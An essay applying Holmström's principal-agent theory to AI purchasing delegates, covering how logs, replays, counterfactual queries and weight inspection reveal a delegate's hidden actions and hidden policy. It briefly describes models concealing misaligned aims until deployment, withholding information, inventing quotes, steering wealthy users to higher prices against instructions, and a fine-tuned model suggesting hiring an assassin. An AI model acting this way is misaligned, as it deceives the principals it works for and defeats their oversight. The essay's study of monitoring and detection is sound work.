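# Hidden action and hidden type when an AI delegate can be logged, replayed and queried

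## What a principal cannot see in a human agent and can see in an AI delegate

The principal-agent problem arises when a person or firm (the principal) hires someone (the agent) to act for it and cannot see everything the agent does or knows. A patient is the principal of a physician, shareholders are the principals of their company's managers, and a landlord is the principal of a tenant who pays rent as a share of the crop. Arrow (1984) explained in *The Economics of Agency* that in all these relations the agent chooses among several actions, and the choice affects both parties. Before the agent chooses, the principal sets a rule that ties the agent's fee to whatever the principal will be able to observe. Arrow noted that the arrangement becomes interesting only under uncertainty, because if each action led to one fixed outcome, the principal could work out the action from the outcome and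 pay accordingly.

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give a small numerical example from which we can calculate how much a principal loses by not seeing an agent's effort. The agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort at a personal cost of 1, or make a high effort at a personal cost of 2. Doing nothing earns the principal nothing. Moderate effort earns the principal 1 or 7 with equal probability, and high effort earns 7 with probability 5/6 and 1 otherwise. A principal who receives 1 may suspect moderate effort but cannot be sure of it. If the principal could see the effort, it would pay 2 for high effort and keep 4 of the expected 6. Because it sees only the earnings, its best contract pays the agent 3 when the earnings are 7 and nothing otherwise, which is just enough to make high effort worthwhile. The agent's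 expected pay is then 2.5, and the principal keeps 3.5, which is 0.5 less than if it could see the effort.

### Hidden action, hidden type and hidden information

Hidden action is anything the agent does, once the agreement is made, that the principal cannot observe. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016) on contract theory gives the example of motor insurance, where a driver with full cover may grow careless and the insurer sees the accident but not the driving.

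Hidden type is a lasting characteristic of the agent, fixed before the agreement, that the principal cannot observe. People who apply for life insurance differ in their chances of dying young, and some of them know more about those chances than the company does. Arrow pointed out that if the company charges everyone the same premium, high-risk applicants buy more cover and low-risk applicants buy less.

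With hidden information, the principal sees what the agent did but not the facts the agent acted on, and so cannot judge the action. A motorist can see that the garage has fitted new brake discs but cannot tell whether the old ones needed replacing, because only the mechanic saw them with the wheel off.

Textbooks usually call hidden action "moral hazard" and hidden type "adverse selection". Both names come from the insurance trade, and Arrow thought they fitted only special cases. He also grouped hidden type with hidden information, since in both the agent knows something the principal does not. Separating them is useful when the agent is a machine, because a firm may record every fact the machine acted on and still not know what rule it follows.

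A principal can address hidden action by paying for results or monitoring the agent. To address hidden type, it can test candidates before hiring them or offer a choice of terms that will lead different types to choose differently, which economists call screening.

### A purchasing delegate

Suppose a firm places 10,000 orders a year for parts and supplies, and its rule is to get quotes from five suppliers and take the best offer. If the buyer is an employee, the firm sees the orders and the prices, but not whether the buyer called all five suppliers or called one and invented the other four quotes. It also can't see whether the buyer has a lasting preference for one supplier, perhaps a former colleague's company. If the buyer passes over the cheapest quote because someone hinted that delivery would be late, the firm sees the choice but not the hint.

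Suppose an AI delegate, a system that negotiates or transacts for a principal, replaces the buyer. Such systems are recent. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) treats OpenAI's January 2025 release of Operator, which ordered groceries and booked flights through a web browser, as a turning point. The purchasing delegate's hidden action is whether it asked five suppliers for quotes or one. Its hidden type is a rule it acquired in training that favours one supplier on about 1 order in 5,000. On those orders, about two a year, it picks that supplier over a slightly better offer, and on all the others it buys well. Nobody at the firm knows of the rule, and perhaps nobody at the company that trained the model does either.

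An AI delegate can have a hidden type that nobody intended. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026), which studies personal AI agents that recommend products to their users, does not assume that the agent has intentions or a utility function and treats it as a function from context to prices. The paper uses "adversarial delegation" for a pattern in which the agent recommends higher prices on average to users whom the context marks as wealthy, even when the user has told it not to. This pattern is lasting and can exist before the user's first request, so it counts as a hidden type even if the agent has nothing like a motive.

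The absence of a motive also weakens performance pay, the usual remedy. Kolt observes that such pay works by appealing to the agent's self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Building self-interest into them would create the conflict that agency law exists to manage. A bonus for good purchases gives the delegate no reason to drop a supplier it favours, so the firm has to rely much more on what it can see.

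### The policy, and four levels of access to it

An AI delegate's "type" can be defined exactly as its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. The situation is everything the model has before it when it decides, including its instructions, the descriptions of the tools it may use and the whole exchange so far. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes an agent's run in this notation. At step k, the agent is in situation s_k and draws an action a_k from π(·|s_k). A tool then returns a result o_k, and the run goes on to the next step.

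In the purchasing case, s might be an order for 400 bearings with no quotes yet. The policy might give a probability of 0.97 to requesting five quotes, 0.02 to requesting one and 0.01 to everything else. A request to a single supplier is then one draw from that distribution. The hidden action is the action drawn, and the hidden type is the full set of probabilities in every situation the delegate could meet, including the many it never will.

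A principal can have access to the delegate at four levels.

| Access | A question the purchasing firm could put | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the log | How many suppliers did the delegate ask on order 4,417? | A record of what it received, did and got back at each step |
| Replaying a recorded situation | Would it have chosen the same supplier if the two names had been swapped? | The complete recorded situation and the same model |
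| Querying any situation | What would it do with an order ten times the usual size? | A working interface to the model |
| Inspecting the weights | Does anything inside the model respond unusually to one supplier's name? | The model itself |

Replaying a delegate's run takes more care than reading its log. Shah lists five things an investigator can do at a recorded step: redraw the action from the same policy, force a different action, replace the tool's result, edit the history, or swap in another model from there on. Because the policy is probabilistic, a single rerun shows little, so Shah's method runs the delegate forward many times and compares the spread of outcomes. Models that a company hosts for many customers also vary between runs even at temperature 0, which should remove randomness, but Shah found that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed replayed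 exactly. Tool results can also change between runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) separates a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay against frozen responses. In a live rerun of last March's order, a different purchase might reflect only a supplier's new price list.

In a counterfactual query, the firm can invent a case that is not in the record, such as an order from a supplier that does not exist, and see what the delegate does with it. Each call ordinarily returns one sampled action, so the firm must repeat the query to estimate the probability of each action. Some interfaces return output probabilities directly, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists these among the kinds of access an outside auditor might have.

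The weights are the numbers set by training, and together with the surrounding software they determine the policy. Whoever holds them can measure the model's internal activity as well as its answers. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), some techniques that examine the internals detect latent behaviours that sampling from outside misses. But a principal who holds the weights cannot simply read a preference for one supplier from them, as they could read a clause in a contract.

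The levels of access a principal has depend mostly on who runs the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, consider a financial firm whose bought-in AI assistant starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the prompts and the record of tool calls, and can replay the parts it controls. Only the model's supplier can test whether a poisoned training set was the cause. An outside regulator sees inputs and outputs and has to infer the rest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun regard the firm's position as the most common one in practice. They warn that access is often patchy, so an investigator may hold the weights without the training data, or logs without the instructions in force. A principal that buys in its AI delegate is in much the same position as the firm, able to read, replay and query the delegate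 but not to inspect it.

### Opaque, and still open to experiment

The case that machines are easier to examine than people comes from discrimination law. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) considers decisions such as hiring, where a court has to establish whether an applicant's sex or race made a difference. A human manager may lie about the reasons or sincerely not know them. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one feature of any applicant and see whether the decision changes, and can also examine the training data and the objective that the builders chose. Kleinberg and colleagues concede that reading the code is not enough, because "To know what an algorithm will do, one must run it." Their argument relies on investigators being able to run the algorithm repeatedly, which no court can do with a manager.

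They say the benefits arrive only if the law requires firms to store every component of the algorithm, including the training data, and to make it available for examination and experiment. Without such safeguards, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. Their later paper, *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), repeats this condition. The purchasing firm would have to secure the equivalent by contract, since an investigator cannot use a log that nobody kept or a model version that its supplier has retired.

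Their setting is also easier to investigate than the firm's. A hiring algorithm of the kind they had in mind turns an applicant's characteristics into a score, so "change one feature" has a clear meaning, and the law lists the features to suspect. A delegate takes in open-ended text. The firm could easily test for a bias towards a particular supplier if it already suspected one, but it starts without knowing what bias to look for or which orders matter.

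This kind of experiment does not remove the opacity of learned agents that Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe in *An Economy of AI Agents*. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, then adjust it with human ratings or written principles, then add filters and instructions that users generally cannot see. No one writes down the resulting goal at any stage. The rewards that developers specify are incomplete, as contracts are, so although the agents optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". In one of the paper's examples, a model that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code suggested that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin, which the original model did not do. A tester who checked only the code it wrote would have had no reason to look for this behaviour.

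They are more hopeful about effort. Most people dislike work, but developers can in principle design an AI agent with no incentive to shirk. That would remove the most common motive for hidden action, though the agent would still be opaque. Their claims and those of Kleinberg and colleagues can both be true. A modest number of runs can show whether a supplier's name changed the decision on a given order, but predicting what the delegate will do across every order it might receive is a much larger task.

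Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply both hidden action and hidden type directly to language-model agents, including when the principal is itself a model assigning subtasks. They treat the agent as a policy whose parameters the principal cannot usefully observe, and suggest treating deployment, the model's release to the public, as the moment of contract. On that reading, a model that conceals misaligned aims until its release is a case of adverse selection, and a deployed model that gathers information and withholds it from its principal is a case of moral hazard.

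They also respond to the objection that better technology will let principals observe everything. They argue in part that the relevant information may sit in internal computations that people cannot reliably interpret even when they can see them. They add that monitoring is costly, and that if it were free there would be little reason to delegate. Cost matters less for the purchasing firm than for a supervisor who must follow long chains of reasoning, because a short program can count the quote requests on all 10,000 orders. It matters more where someone has to judge, for instance, whether the delegate bargained well. The point about interpretation still fully applies, and it bears on the delegate's type.

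*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) counts a system's unobservable internal operations as a source of moral hazard, and on that reading no log of messages and orders could remove the problem. It is more useful for a principal to classify what the delegate does to the world as action, which a log can capture, and the computation that produces it as type, because that computation is part of the policy.

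Most of the delegate's hidden action disappears once the firm keeps a full log, because the firm can see whether the delegate asked five suppliers or one. Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle explains why such a record is useful: pay should depend on every outcome that carries information about the agent's action. Some hidden action shifts to the companies that train and run the model, whose conduct the firm's log does not cover. The delegate's type also remains hidden. Replays and queries may reveal a rule that favours one supplier, but no finite number of them can show that the delegate has no such rule.

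## Holmström's model and the value of a signal about the agent's action

The informativeness principle comes from a model with one principal, one agent and one choice by the agent that the principal can't see. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) asked when a principal can improve on a contract that pays by results alone, and how to use any further information. His answer covers every kind of signal, however noisy, including a supervisor's report or a delegate's log.

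### The model

The agent chooses an action a, which can be thought of as effort. Effort and luck produce an outcome x, measured in money. The principal sees x but not a, pays the agent s(x) and keeps x − s(x). The agent's utility is U(s) − V(a), where U(s) is the value of the pay to the agent and V(a) is how much the agent dislikes the effort. Each extra dollar adds less to U than the one before, so the agent is risk-averse and prefers a certain payment to a gamble with the same average. The principal may also be risk-averse, or may care only about the average amount they keep.

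Earlier writers modelled luck as a separate random variable. Holmström instead followed the economist James Mirrlees in describing an action by how it changes the probabilities of outcomes. He wrote f(x,a) for the probability density of outcome x when the agent chooses action a, and assumed that more effort shifts probability towards higher outcomes.

The principal picks a pay rule and an action it wants the agent to take, subject to two constraints. The participation constraint requires the agent's expected utility to reach a minimum set by what the agent could get elsewhere. The incentive constraint requires the chosen action to be the one the agent likes best given the pay rule, because nobody can check that the agent took it. This second constraint limits the principal to the second best, when it could otherwise reach the first best.

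To solve the problem, Holmström replaced the incentive constraint with a simpler one, that a little more or a little less effort brings the agent no gain. The best pay rule then satisfies, at every outcome x,

G′(x − s(x)) / U′(s(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x,a) / f(x,a)

The left side is the value of one more dollar to the principal (G′) divided by its value to the agent (U′). The number λ reflects how much utility the agent has to receive. The term f_a is the rate at which the probability of x changes as effort rises, so f_a/f is the proportional rate of change. The number μ measures how much the principal would gain from a slightly looser incentive constraint.

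If μ were zero, the right side would be the same for every outcome, and the two parties would share risk optimally. With a risk-neutral principal, that means a flat wage. Holmström proved that μ is positive whenever effort is costly and affects the outcome. Pay is therefore above the pure risk-sharing level at outcomes that extra effort makes more likely, and below it at outcomes that extra effort makes less likely. The size of the difference follows f_a/f, adjusted for the agent's risk aversion.

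The same logic explains the contract in Dütting and colleagues' numerical example, which paid 3 when earnings were 7 and nothing otherwise. Earnings of 7 are 5/3 times as likely under high effort as under moderate effort, while earnings of 1 are only a third as likely. The best contract therefore puts all the pay on the outcome that most strongly indicates high effort.

Statisticians use ratios of this kind to estimate an unknown quantity from data, so the principal appears to be inferring the agent's action from x. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) called this surprising, because the principal in the model designed the contract, knows the agent's preferences, and can predict the action before seeing any outcome. Pay has to depend on x only because the agent would slack otherwise.

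### Why the problem needs a costly, unseen action and a risk-averse agent

If effort costs the agent nothing, the problem disappears. Holmström considered an agent for whom effort is free up to some level and impossible beyond it. Such an agent supplies that level for a flat wage, and the principal gets the first best. It therefore matters whether an AI delegate has any cost of effort, which the next section discusses. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) keeps this cost in its definition when it applies moral hazard to language models.

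The problem also disappears if the agent is risk-neutral, because the principal can rent out the business. In the example from Dütting and colleagues, the principal could charge the agent a fixed 4 and let the agent keep all the earnings. An agent who makes a high effort then gains 3 with probability 5/6 and loses 3 with probability 1/6. The average gain of 2 just covers the cost of the effort, and any other action leaves the agent worse off. The principal gets 4, as much as if it could see the effort. This works only if the agent can pay 3 out of pocket when earnings are low. Dütting and colleagues rule out negative payments, so the principal in their example loses 0.5 even though the agent is risk-neutral.

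If the principal can see the action, it can use a forcing contract, which pays the normal wage for the agreed action and penalises any other. The agent takes the agreed action because every alternative is worse, and bears no risk because pay no longer depends on luck. The penalty must outweigh what the agent saves by slacking, and the agent must be certain that complying will avoid it.

A principal can sometimes use a forcing contract without seeing the action. Suppose the outcome x equals effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. An agent who makes the agreed effort can never produce less than that effort, so any lower outcome proves slacking. The principal can pay a flat wage for outcomes at or above that level and impose a heavy penalty for lower ones, which a compliant agent never pays. Holmström's main results exclude this case by assuming that effort changes the odds of outcomes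 smoothly and never makes any of them impossible. A log that shows the action makes a forcing contract possible again, because the log of a delegate that asked five suppliers cannot read "asked one supplier".

### The repairman

In Holmström's example, a repairman's effort a sets the average time before a machine breaks down. The running time x follows an exponential distribution with mean a, and each unit of running time earns the principal one unit of money. The principal is risk-neutral, and the repairman's utility is 2√s − a², where s is his pay. For this distribution f_a/f equals (x − a)/a², so a longer run than average counts in his favour and a shorter one counts against him. Holmström set λ at 1/2, so welfare is the principal's expected profit plus half of the repairman's expected utility.

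If the principal can see the effort, μ = 0 and the formula becomes √s = 1/2, so the repairman gets a flat 1/4. The best effort maximises a − a²/2, which gives a = 1.

If the principal cannot see the effort, a flat payment of 1/4 would lead the repairman to do nothing. The solution now has μ = a³, where a satisfies 4a³ + 2λa = 1, which gives a = 1/2 and pay of (x + 1/2)²/4. The repairman's utility from that pay is x + 1/2, so his expected utility from effort a, net of the cost of effort, is a + 1/2 − a², which is largest at a = 1/2.

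| | Effort seen | Effort unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Effort a | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pay | 1/4, whatever happens | (x + 1/2)²/4 |
| Principal's expected profit | 3/4 | 3/16 |
| Repairman's expected utility | 0 | 3/4 |
| Welfare at λ = 1/2 | 3/4 | 9/16 |

A repairman whose machine breaks immediately is paid 1/16. He is paid 1/4 if it runs for its average time of 1/2, and his pay rises more and more steeply after that.

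The repairman does better with hidden effort in the table only because the comparison fixes λ and not his utility. Suppose instead that he must receive a utility of 3/4 in both cases. A principal who can see the effort then asks for about 0.76, pays a flat 0.44 and keeps 0.32. A principal who cannot see it keeps 0.19, so not observing the action costs the principal 0.13. When effort is observable, a forcing contract recovers this amount by paying 0.44 for an effort of 0.76 and nothing for any other effort. The repairman gets 3/4 if he complies and at most 0 otherwise.

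### When a second signal has value

Suppose the principal can also see a signal y, such as a supervisor's report, and can make pay depend on it. Holmström called y valuable if some contract s(x,y) makes both parties better off than the best contract s(x). He proved that y is valuable exactly when it is informative about a, meaning that the joint probability of x and y cannot be split as

f(x,y;a) = g(x,y) · h(x,a)

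When the split is possible, the action a affects the probability of x, but the probability of y given x is the same whatever the agent did. Statisticians then call x a sufficient statistic for a.

Half of the proof shows that an uninformative signal is worthless because making pay depend on it only adds risk. If a contract's pay varies with y, the principal can replace the varying payment, for each x, with the fixed payment that gives the agent the same expected utility. Since the odds of y given x do not depend on the action, every action is worth as much to the agent as before, so the agent chooses the same one. A risk-averse agent accepts a fixed payment lower than the average of the varying payments, so the principal pays no more on average, and usually less.

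The other half shows that any informative signal helps. If the split fails, then at some outcomes x there is a set of signal values that extra effort makes relatively more likely. The principal can raise pay slightly when y falls in that set and lower it slightly when it does not, by amounts that leave the agent's expected utility at the agreed effort unchanged. Because pay did not vary with y before, a small enough gamble on y hardly hurts even a risk-averse agent. But the agent now has more to gain from working harder, and the principal benefits because μ is positive. Noise alone therefore cannot make a signal useless, though a noisy signal should have only a small effect on pay.

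A signal can be informative even if the agent has no influence on it. In an extension of the repairman example, the machine can also fail because of a part he does not service, which lasts k on average. If the principal learns which part failed, it should pay him more for the same running time when the other part failed, because his own part had lasted at least that long. Recording the cause also lowers the cost of giving him incentives. Without the record, μ is a³(1 + a/k)², and with it, μ is a³(1 + a/k), so the record halves μ if the two parts last equally long on average.

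The same reasoning applies to a firm that buys parts through an employee. A clerk's retyped copy of an invoice adds nothing to what the original shows about how many suppliers the buyer called. The market price of steel that week is informative, because a high invoice in a week of cheap steel suggests that the buyer did not shop around. A record of the buyer's phone calls is more direct evidence. The Nobel lecture gives the example of a burglary policy where the householder's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not the size of the loss. Since the size of the loss carries no information about the precautions, the householder should pay a fixed amount towards any claim and the insurer should cover the rest.

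Holmström noted that, under mild conditions, a principal can improve on s(x) by adding a term that depends only on whether y falls in one region, such as whether the buyer made at least five calls. This might explain why such pass-or-fail terms are common. He also noted that a principal can save money by observing y only when the outcome is bad, or by deciding at random whether to observe it. Both kinds of check are still informative, and the saving may be worth more than the information lost.

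Random checks are especially effective if the signal is precise. In a footnote, Holmström pointed out that if the check reveals the action *a* itself and the principal can impose heavy penalties, an arbitrarily low probability of checking is enough to deter the agent. Suppose that skipping four phone calls saves the buyer effort worth $20 to him. A check on one order in fifty deters him once the penalty exceeds $1,000, and a check on one in a thousand does so once it exceeds $20,000. In practice the buyer's wealth limits the penalty, so the firm must check with at least some minimum frequency. Deterrence also depends on the agent responding to the prospect of a penalty, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) notes that a contract is an incentive for an AI agent only if the agent's policy can act on it. If the policy cannot, a random check is useful only for the information it provides.

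Holmström proves that an informative signal has some value, but not how much. Its value is at most that of observing the action a directly, which is sometimes close to zero. Mirrlees found such a case, in which output equals effort plus normally distributed noise. Extremely low output is then overwhelming evidence of low effort, so a principal can get as close as it likes to the first best using output alone, by imposing a very harsh penalty only when output is extremely low.

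Comparing two signals is also harder than deciding whether to add one. *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (Xia, 2025) compares pairs of performance measures where neither contains the other. For each measure, Xia considers every pattern of expected reward that the principal could create with payments between fixed limits. One measure is at least as cheap as another in all moral hazard problems of this kind exactly when its set of patterns contains the other's.

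### What a replay adds once the log shows the action

Holmström had supervisors and accounting systems in mind, and his paper does not consider an agent that can be rerun. The claims below are inferred from his condition, and he did not state them himself.

He noted that the condition extends to a principal who already has one signal, y₁, and is considering another, y₂. The second signal is worthless if

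f(x,y₁,y₂;a) = h(x,y₁,a) · g(x,y₁,y₂)

Let y₁ be the entry in the purchasing delegate's log that shows how many suppliers it asked, and suppose the log is accurate, so that y₁ equals the action a. Any combination in which the entry differs from the action has probability zero. When they match, the probability of x and y₂ given the action equals their probability given the entry. So we can set h to 1 if y₁ = a and 0 otherwise, and let g be the probability of x and y₂ given y₁. This split works for any y₂.

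It follows that once the log shows the action, nothing else is informative about it. The price the firm paid adds nothing about whether the delegate asked five suppliers or one. Neither does a replay. If the log shows that the delegate asked one supplier and the firm reruns that order a hundred times and sees five requests every time, the delegate still asked one supplier on the day. (If the firm doubted the log, replays would regain some value, since an entry showing something the policy almost never does is more likely to be a recording error.)

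But the replays give the firm information about the policy. Suppose one supplier's offer on an order is slightly worse than the best. A sound policy would pick that supplier by mistake 10% of the time, and a biased policy would pick it 90% of the time. The firm considers only these two policies and initially thinks the sound one nine times as likely. The log shows that the delegate picked the supplier, which is nine times as likely under the biased policy, so the odds are now even. The firm then replays the order ten times, and the delegate picks the same supplier nine times. Each of those nine replays multiplies the odds of bias by 9, and the other divides them by 9, so the biased policy is now about 43 million times as likely as the sound one. The replays added nothing to what the log showed about the delegate's action on the original order.

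When the unknown is the policy θ instead of the action, θ takes the place of a in Holmström's condition. The probability of the logged action a and one replayed action z in situation s is π_θ(a|s) · π_θ(z|s). The second factor depends on θ, so the replay can't be factored out, and it can be valuable for inferring the policy even though it had no value for inferring the action.

The outcome, by contrast, is uninformative in both cases. Once the firm knows the situation and the action, whether the parts arrive late depends on the supplier and the weather, not on the rule that led the delegate to choose that supplier. Late delivery may still show that the choice was poor, and the firm can learn from it which suppliers to avoid. But this is evidence about suppliers, and using it to judge the delegate's policy would add noise to information the log already contains.

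In the extension of Holmström's model that comes closest to describing a policy, the agent learns something, z, after agreeing to the contract and before acting. The agent's choice is then a function a(z), and a principal who sees one action has seen one value of that function. The main result still holds, except in coincidental cases that any small change in the numbers would remove. The principal can work out the whole function because it knows what the agent wants, but a firm with an AI delegate usually cannot. The firm therefore has to infer the delegate's policy, whereas in the original model inference was only a way of describing the pay rule.

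In Holmström's 1979 model, a signal is valuable because the principal can make pay depend on it. What a firm learns about its AI delegate's policy is valuable mainly for deciding whether to keep, restrict or replace the delegate, and on what terms to use it.

### Actions that are not close to each other

Holmström's method guards only against small deviations from the agreed action. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2018), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, point out that many temptations are larger. In their example, adapted from earlier work, an agent can invest in a project within the firm's expertise, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a far-fetched project that interests them personally. A record of hours in the office is informative about shirking. But if the agent's real temptation is the far-fetched project, which also involves long hours in the office,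 the record has no value.

Chaigneau and colleagues define a globally informative signal as one that helps to distinguish the action the principal wants from every other action. Such a signal can still have no value. In one of their examples, the agent can exert effort or slack in one of two ways, and the signal can take two values. When output is high, each value of the signal is evidence against a different way of slacking. Paying more for either value makes one kind of slacking less attractive and the other more attractive by the same amount, so the best contract ignores the signal. Such cases depend on an exact balance, and the paper proves that, outside a set of parameter values with measure zero, a globally informative signal has value whenever the first best is out of reach.

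This qualification affects partial logs more than complete ones. A log that only counts quote requests shows whether a delegate asked five suppliers or one, but not whether a delegate that asked five took the best offer or the second best. A log of every message and order shows both. The argument about replays is unaffected because it relies only on the half of the principle under which uninformative signals are worthless, which Chaigneau and colleagues show holds without Holmström's shortcut.

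Holmström remarked that an informative signal may not improve the contract if the principal considers only contracts of a certain form. *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2017) shows that the same can happen when there are limits on pay, for instance when it cannot fall below zero. If the best contract already pays the minimum after a bad result, a signal that confirms the agent's poor effort cannot reduce pay any further.

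The other amendment comes from Holmström's work with Paul Milgrom on agents who have several tasks. In the Nobel lecture, he describes a salesperson whose sales can be measured perfectly but whose effect on the firm's reputation is very hard to measure. If the two tasks compete for time, the firm should weaken the reward for sales, and if it has no measure of reputation at all, it may be best to offer no performance pay. He connects this to Wells Fargo, where branch managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. Similarly, a firm that paid its human buyer for each quote could expect the buyer to collect plenty of quotes, some from suppliers the buyer knew to be expensive, and to spend less time bargaining. Having an exact record of one part of the agent's conduct does not mean the firm should reward that part.

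### Agents who can shape all the measures

In Holmström's model the agent controls one quantity, effort, and the link between effort and the probabilities is fixed. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun (2021), in *Contracting on Aggregated Accounting Estimates*, argue that a chief executive has far more freedom than this. In their model the agent chooses the entire joint distribution of the outcomes the principal cares about and the measures it can use in a contract. The agent's cost grows as this distribution moves away from the one the agent would choose without incentives. With a risk-neutral principal, the best contract satisfies

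1 / U′(s(x)) = λ − η + B(x) − s(x)

where B(x) is the value of the outcome to the principal and η is a constant. The ratio f_a/f has gone. Pay depends on what the outcome is worth and no longer on what it reveals about the agent's action.

This changes the informativeness principle. If the principal can contract on what it values, no further measure helps. Otherwise, pay should depend on the principal's best estimate of what it values, and a measure is useful to the extent that it improves that estimate. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun use this to explain why firms pay executives on net income. Revenue is often noisier than expenses, so under Banker and Datar's older theory the contract should give revenue less weight. If shareholders care equally about a dollar of each, Bonham and Riggs-Cragun's model weights them equally, as net income does.

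Georgiadis, Ravid and Szentes (2022), in *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems*, study an agent who can choose any distribution of output. Such an agent can deviate in many directions, and any given level of output is evidence against some deviations and in favour of others. They conclude that "there is no natural notion of informativeness of the output". The contract instead compensates the agent for the marginal cost of making each level of output more likely. If higher output is always more costly to produce, pay never falls as output rises. In Holmström's model, pay can fall when a higher result suggests good luck more strongly than hard work.

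How far this affects a delegate's log depends on who writes it. A delegate that writes its own summaries and emails suppliers can influence almost any measure based on those summaries and emails, including how satisfied the suppliers say they are. The firm would be wise to treat such measures as Bonham and Riggs-Cragun suggest, as estimates of varying quality of whether the delegate bought well. If the firm's own software records every quote request and order, the delegate can change an entry only by acting differently, so the log remains evidence about the action.

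These models also show that the conclusion about replays depends on what counts as the action. Bonham and Riggs-Cragun quote Oliver Hart and Holmström's observation that choosing a strategy for responding to whatever the agent learns amounts to choosing a distribution over outcomes. An AI delegate's policy is such a strategy. If we called the whole policy the delegate's action, the log would contain only one draw from it for each situation that arose, and a replay would be informative about the action after all. A good reason to call the policy a type instead is that training fixed it before the firm agreed to anything, and the delegate does not choose a new one when the firm changes the terms.

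## How a complete record removes the delegate's hidden actions, and where it falls short

The argument about replays assumed an accurate log of the delegate's actions. To see what such a log contains and what a firm can do with it, suppose purchase order 4,417 is for 400 bearings, due in 14 days.

### One order, step by step

| Step | What the delegate has before it | What it does | What comes back |
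|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its instructions and the order | Requests quotes from suppliers A, B, C, D and E | Five quotes, the lowest $4,900 from B and the next $5,050 from C, both with delivery in 10 days |
| 2 | All of the above | Writes a comparison that rules out B for late delivery | Confirmation that the purchasing system saved it |
| 3 | All of the above | Orders from C | C's confirmation at $5,050 |

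The last three columns are the situation, action and tool result in Shah's notation. Each situation is the previous one plus the latest action and result. The record therefore contains everything that reached the delegate along the way and could affect step 3, and omits only what training left in the weights.

The firm can now see the number of suppliers in step 1. If the delegate invented a quote, the price would appear in the comparison at step 2 but in none of the results from step 1, and a short program can check every order for such mismatches. The record also shows an ordinary mistake. The delegate ruled out supplier B even though it offered delivery in 10 days, so the firm paid $150 too much.

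*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that saves an entry each time an agent calls its model, calls a tool or chooses what to run next. Each entry holds the input, the output and details such as the model version and sampling settings. In tests on small agents, an entry took about 23 microseconds to record and at most 1.44 kilobytes to store. If a delegate generated six entries per order, 10,000 orders would need at most about 86 megabytes. Real quotes and instructions are longer, but storage would still cost far less than the parts.

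### No effort to save and no wage to lose

Unlike a human buyer, who saves effort by skipping phone calls, the delegate saves nothing by sending one request instead of five. Whoever pays for the computing bears the small difference in cost.

Since training has already fixed its policy, the delegate also doesn't choose its effort after the firm sets its terms. If the policy gives a probability of 0.02 to asking one supplier, the delegate will do so on about 200 of 10,000 orders, whatever bonus the firm offers. A flat wage is enough for Holmström's agent when effort is free, because he assumed that an agent who is indifferent between actions takes the one the principal prefers. It would not be enough here, because the delegate takes whichever action its policy makes likely.

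A forcing contract works by threatening the agent's pay, so it can't work on an AI delegate, which isn't paid. The firm can instead have its purchasing system reject any order whose log shows fewer than five quote requests and send the delegate back for the rest. It can also rewrite the delegate's instructions or change its tools, and replace the model if that fails. The firm pays only for the record and the check, since it doesn't have to compensate a risk-averse agent for uncertain pay.

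*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) derives a similar result for a customer who pays an AI provider and cannot see which model the provider used. If the customer can afford an inspection that reveals the model, the inspection removes the moral hazard. The payment then falls towards the provider's cost, and the customer gets the first-best payoff minus the price of the inspection.

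There is evidence that language models respond to incentives. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* cites studies in which their behaviour changes with the contract and with how much others can observe, and adds a team game in which one agent pays for queries whose information mostly helps the next agent. For a purchasing delegate, however, a stated payoff would be part of the situation, like any other instruction, and could shift the probabilities of different actions without changing the policy. Telling the delegate that it loses points for asking fewer than five suppliers might help, but the firm would have to measure the effect. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes to measure this responsiveness. For personal agents that work for someone over weeks, it treats tenure, retained memory and reputation as contract terms. These might eventually work as a kind of wage, but a firm does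 not need them to enforce a rule that its purchasing system can check.

Effort does have a cost for the provider, the company that runs the delegate and bills for it. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models effort as the number of tokens an agent uses on a task. The provider may gain by changing that number, so the choice of how many tokens to use is a hidden action of the provider.

### Bad luck or a settled tendency

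Suppose the log of another order, placed before the firm introduced the five-quote check, shows that the delegate asked only one supplier for a quote. The log can't show whether the delegate usually does this with such orders or did it this time by chance. The firm can find out by replaying the recorded situation 100 times.

If the delegate asks only one supplier in 2 of the 100 replays, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is between about 0.5% and 7%. The original shortcut was probably bad luck, and the five-quote check will catch it next time. If the delegate asks only one supplier in 60 of the replays, the same range is about 50% to 69%, and something about this order makes the shortcut likely. The order may have been marked urgent, in which case the firm can remove that word, replay the situation and see whether the rate falls.

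### Finding the step that decided the outcome

On order 4,417, the delegate placed the expensive order at step 3 but had settled on C at step 2. In longer runs, many more steps can separate a decision from its visible result. Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, published in June 2026, is designed to find the decisive step. For each step, it keeps the earlier actions fixed, redraws that step's action from the same policy, and lets the agent run to the end. It repeats this many times and compares how often the outcome is bad with the original run's outcome.

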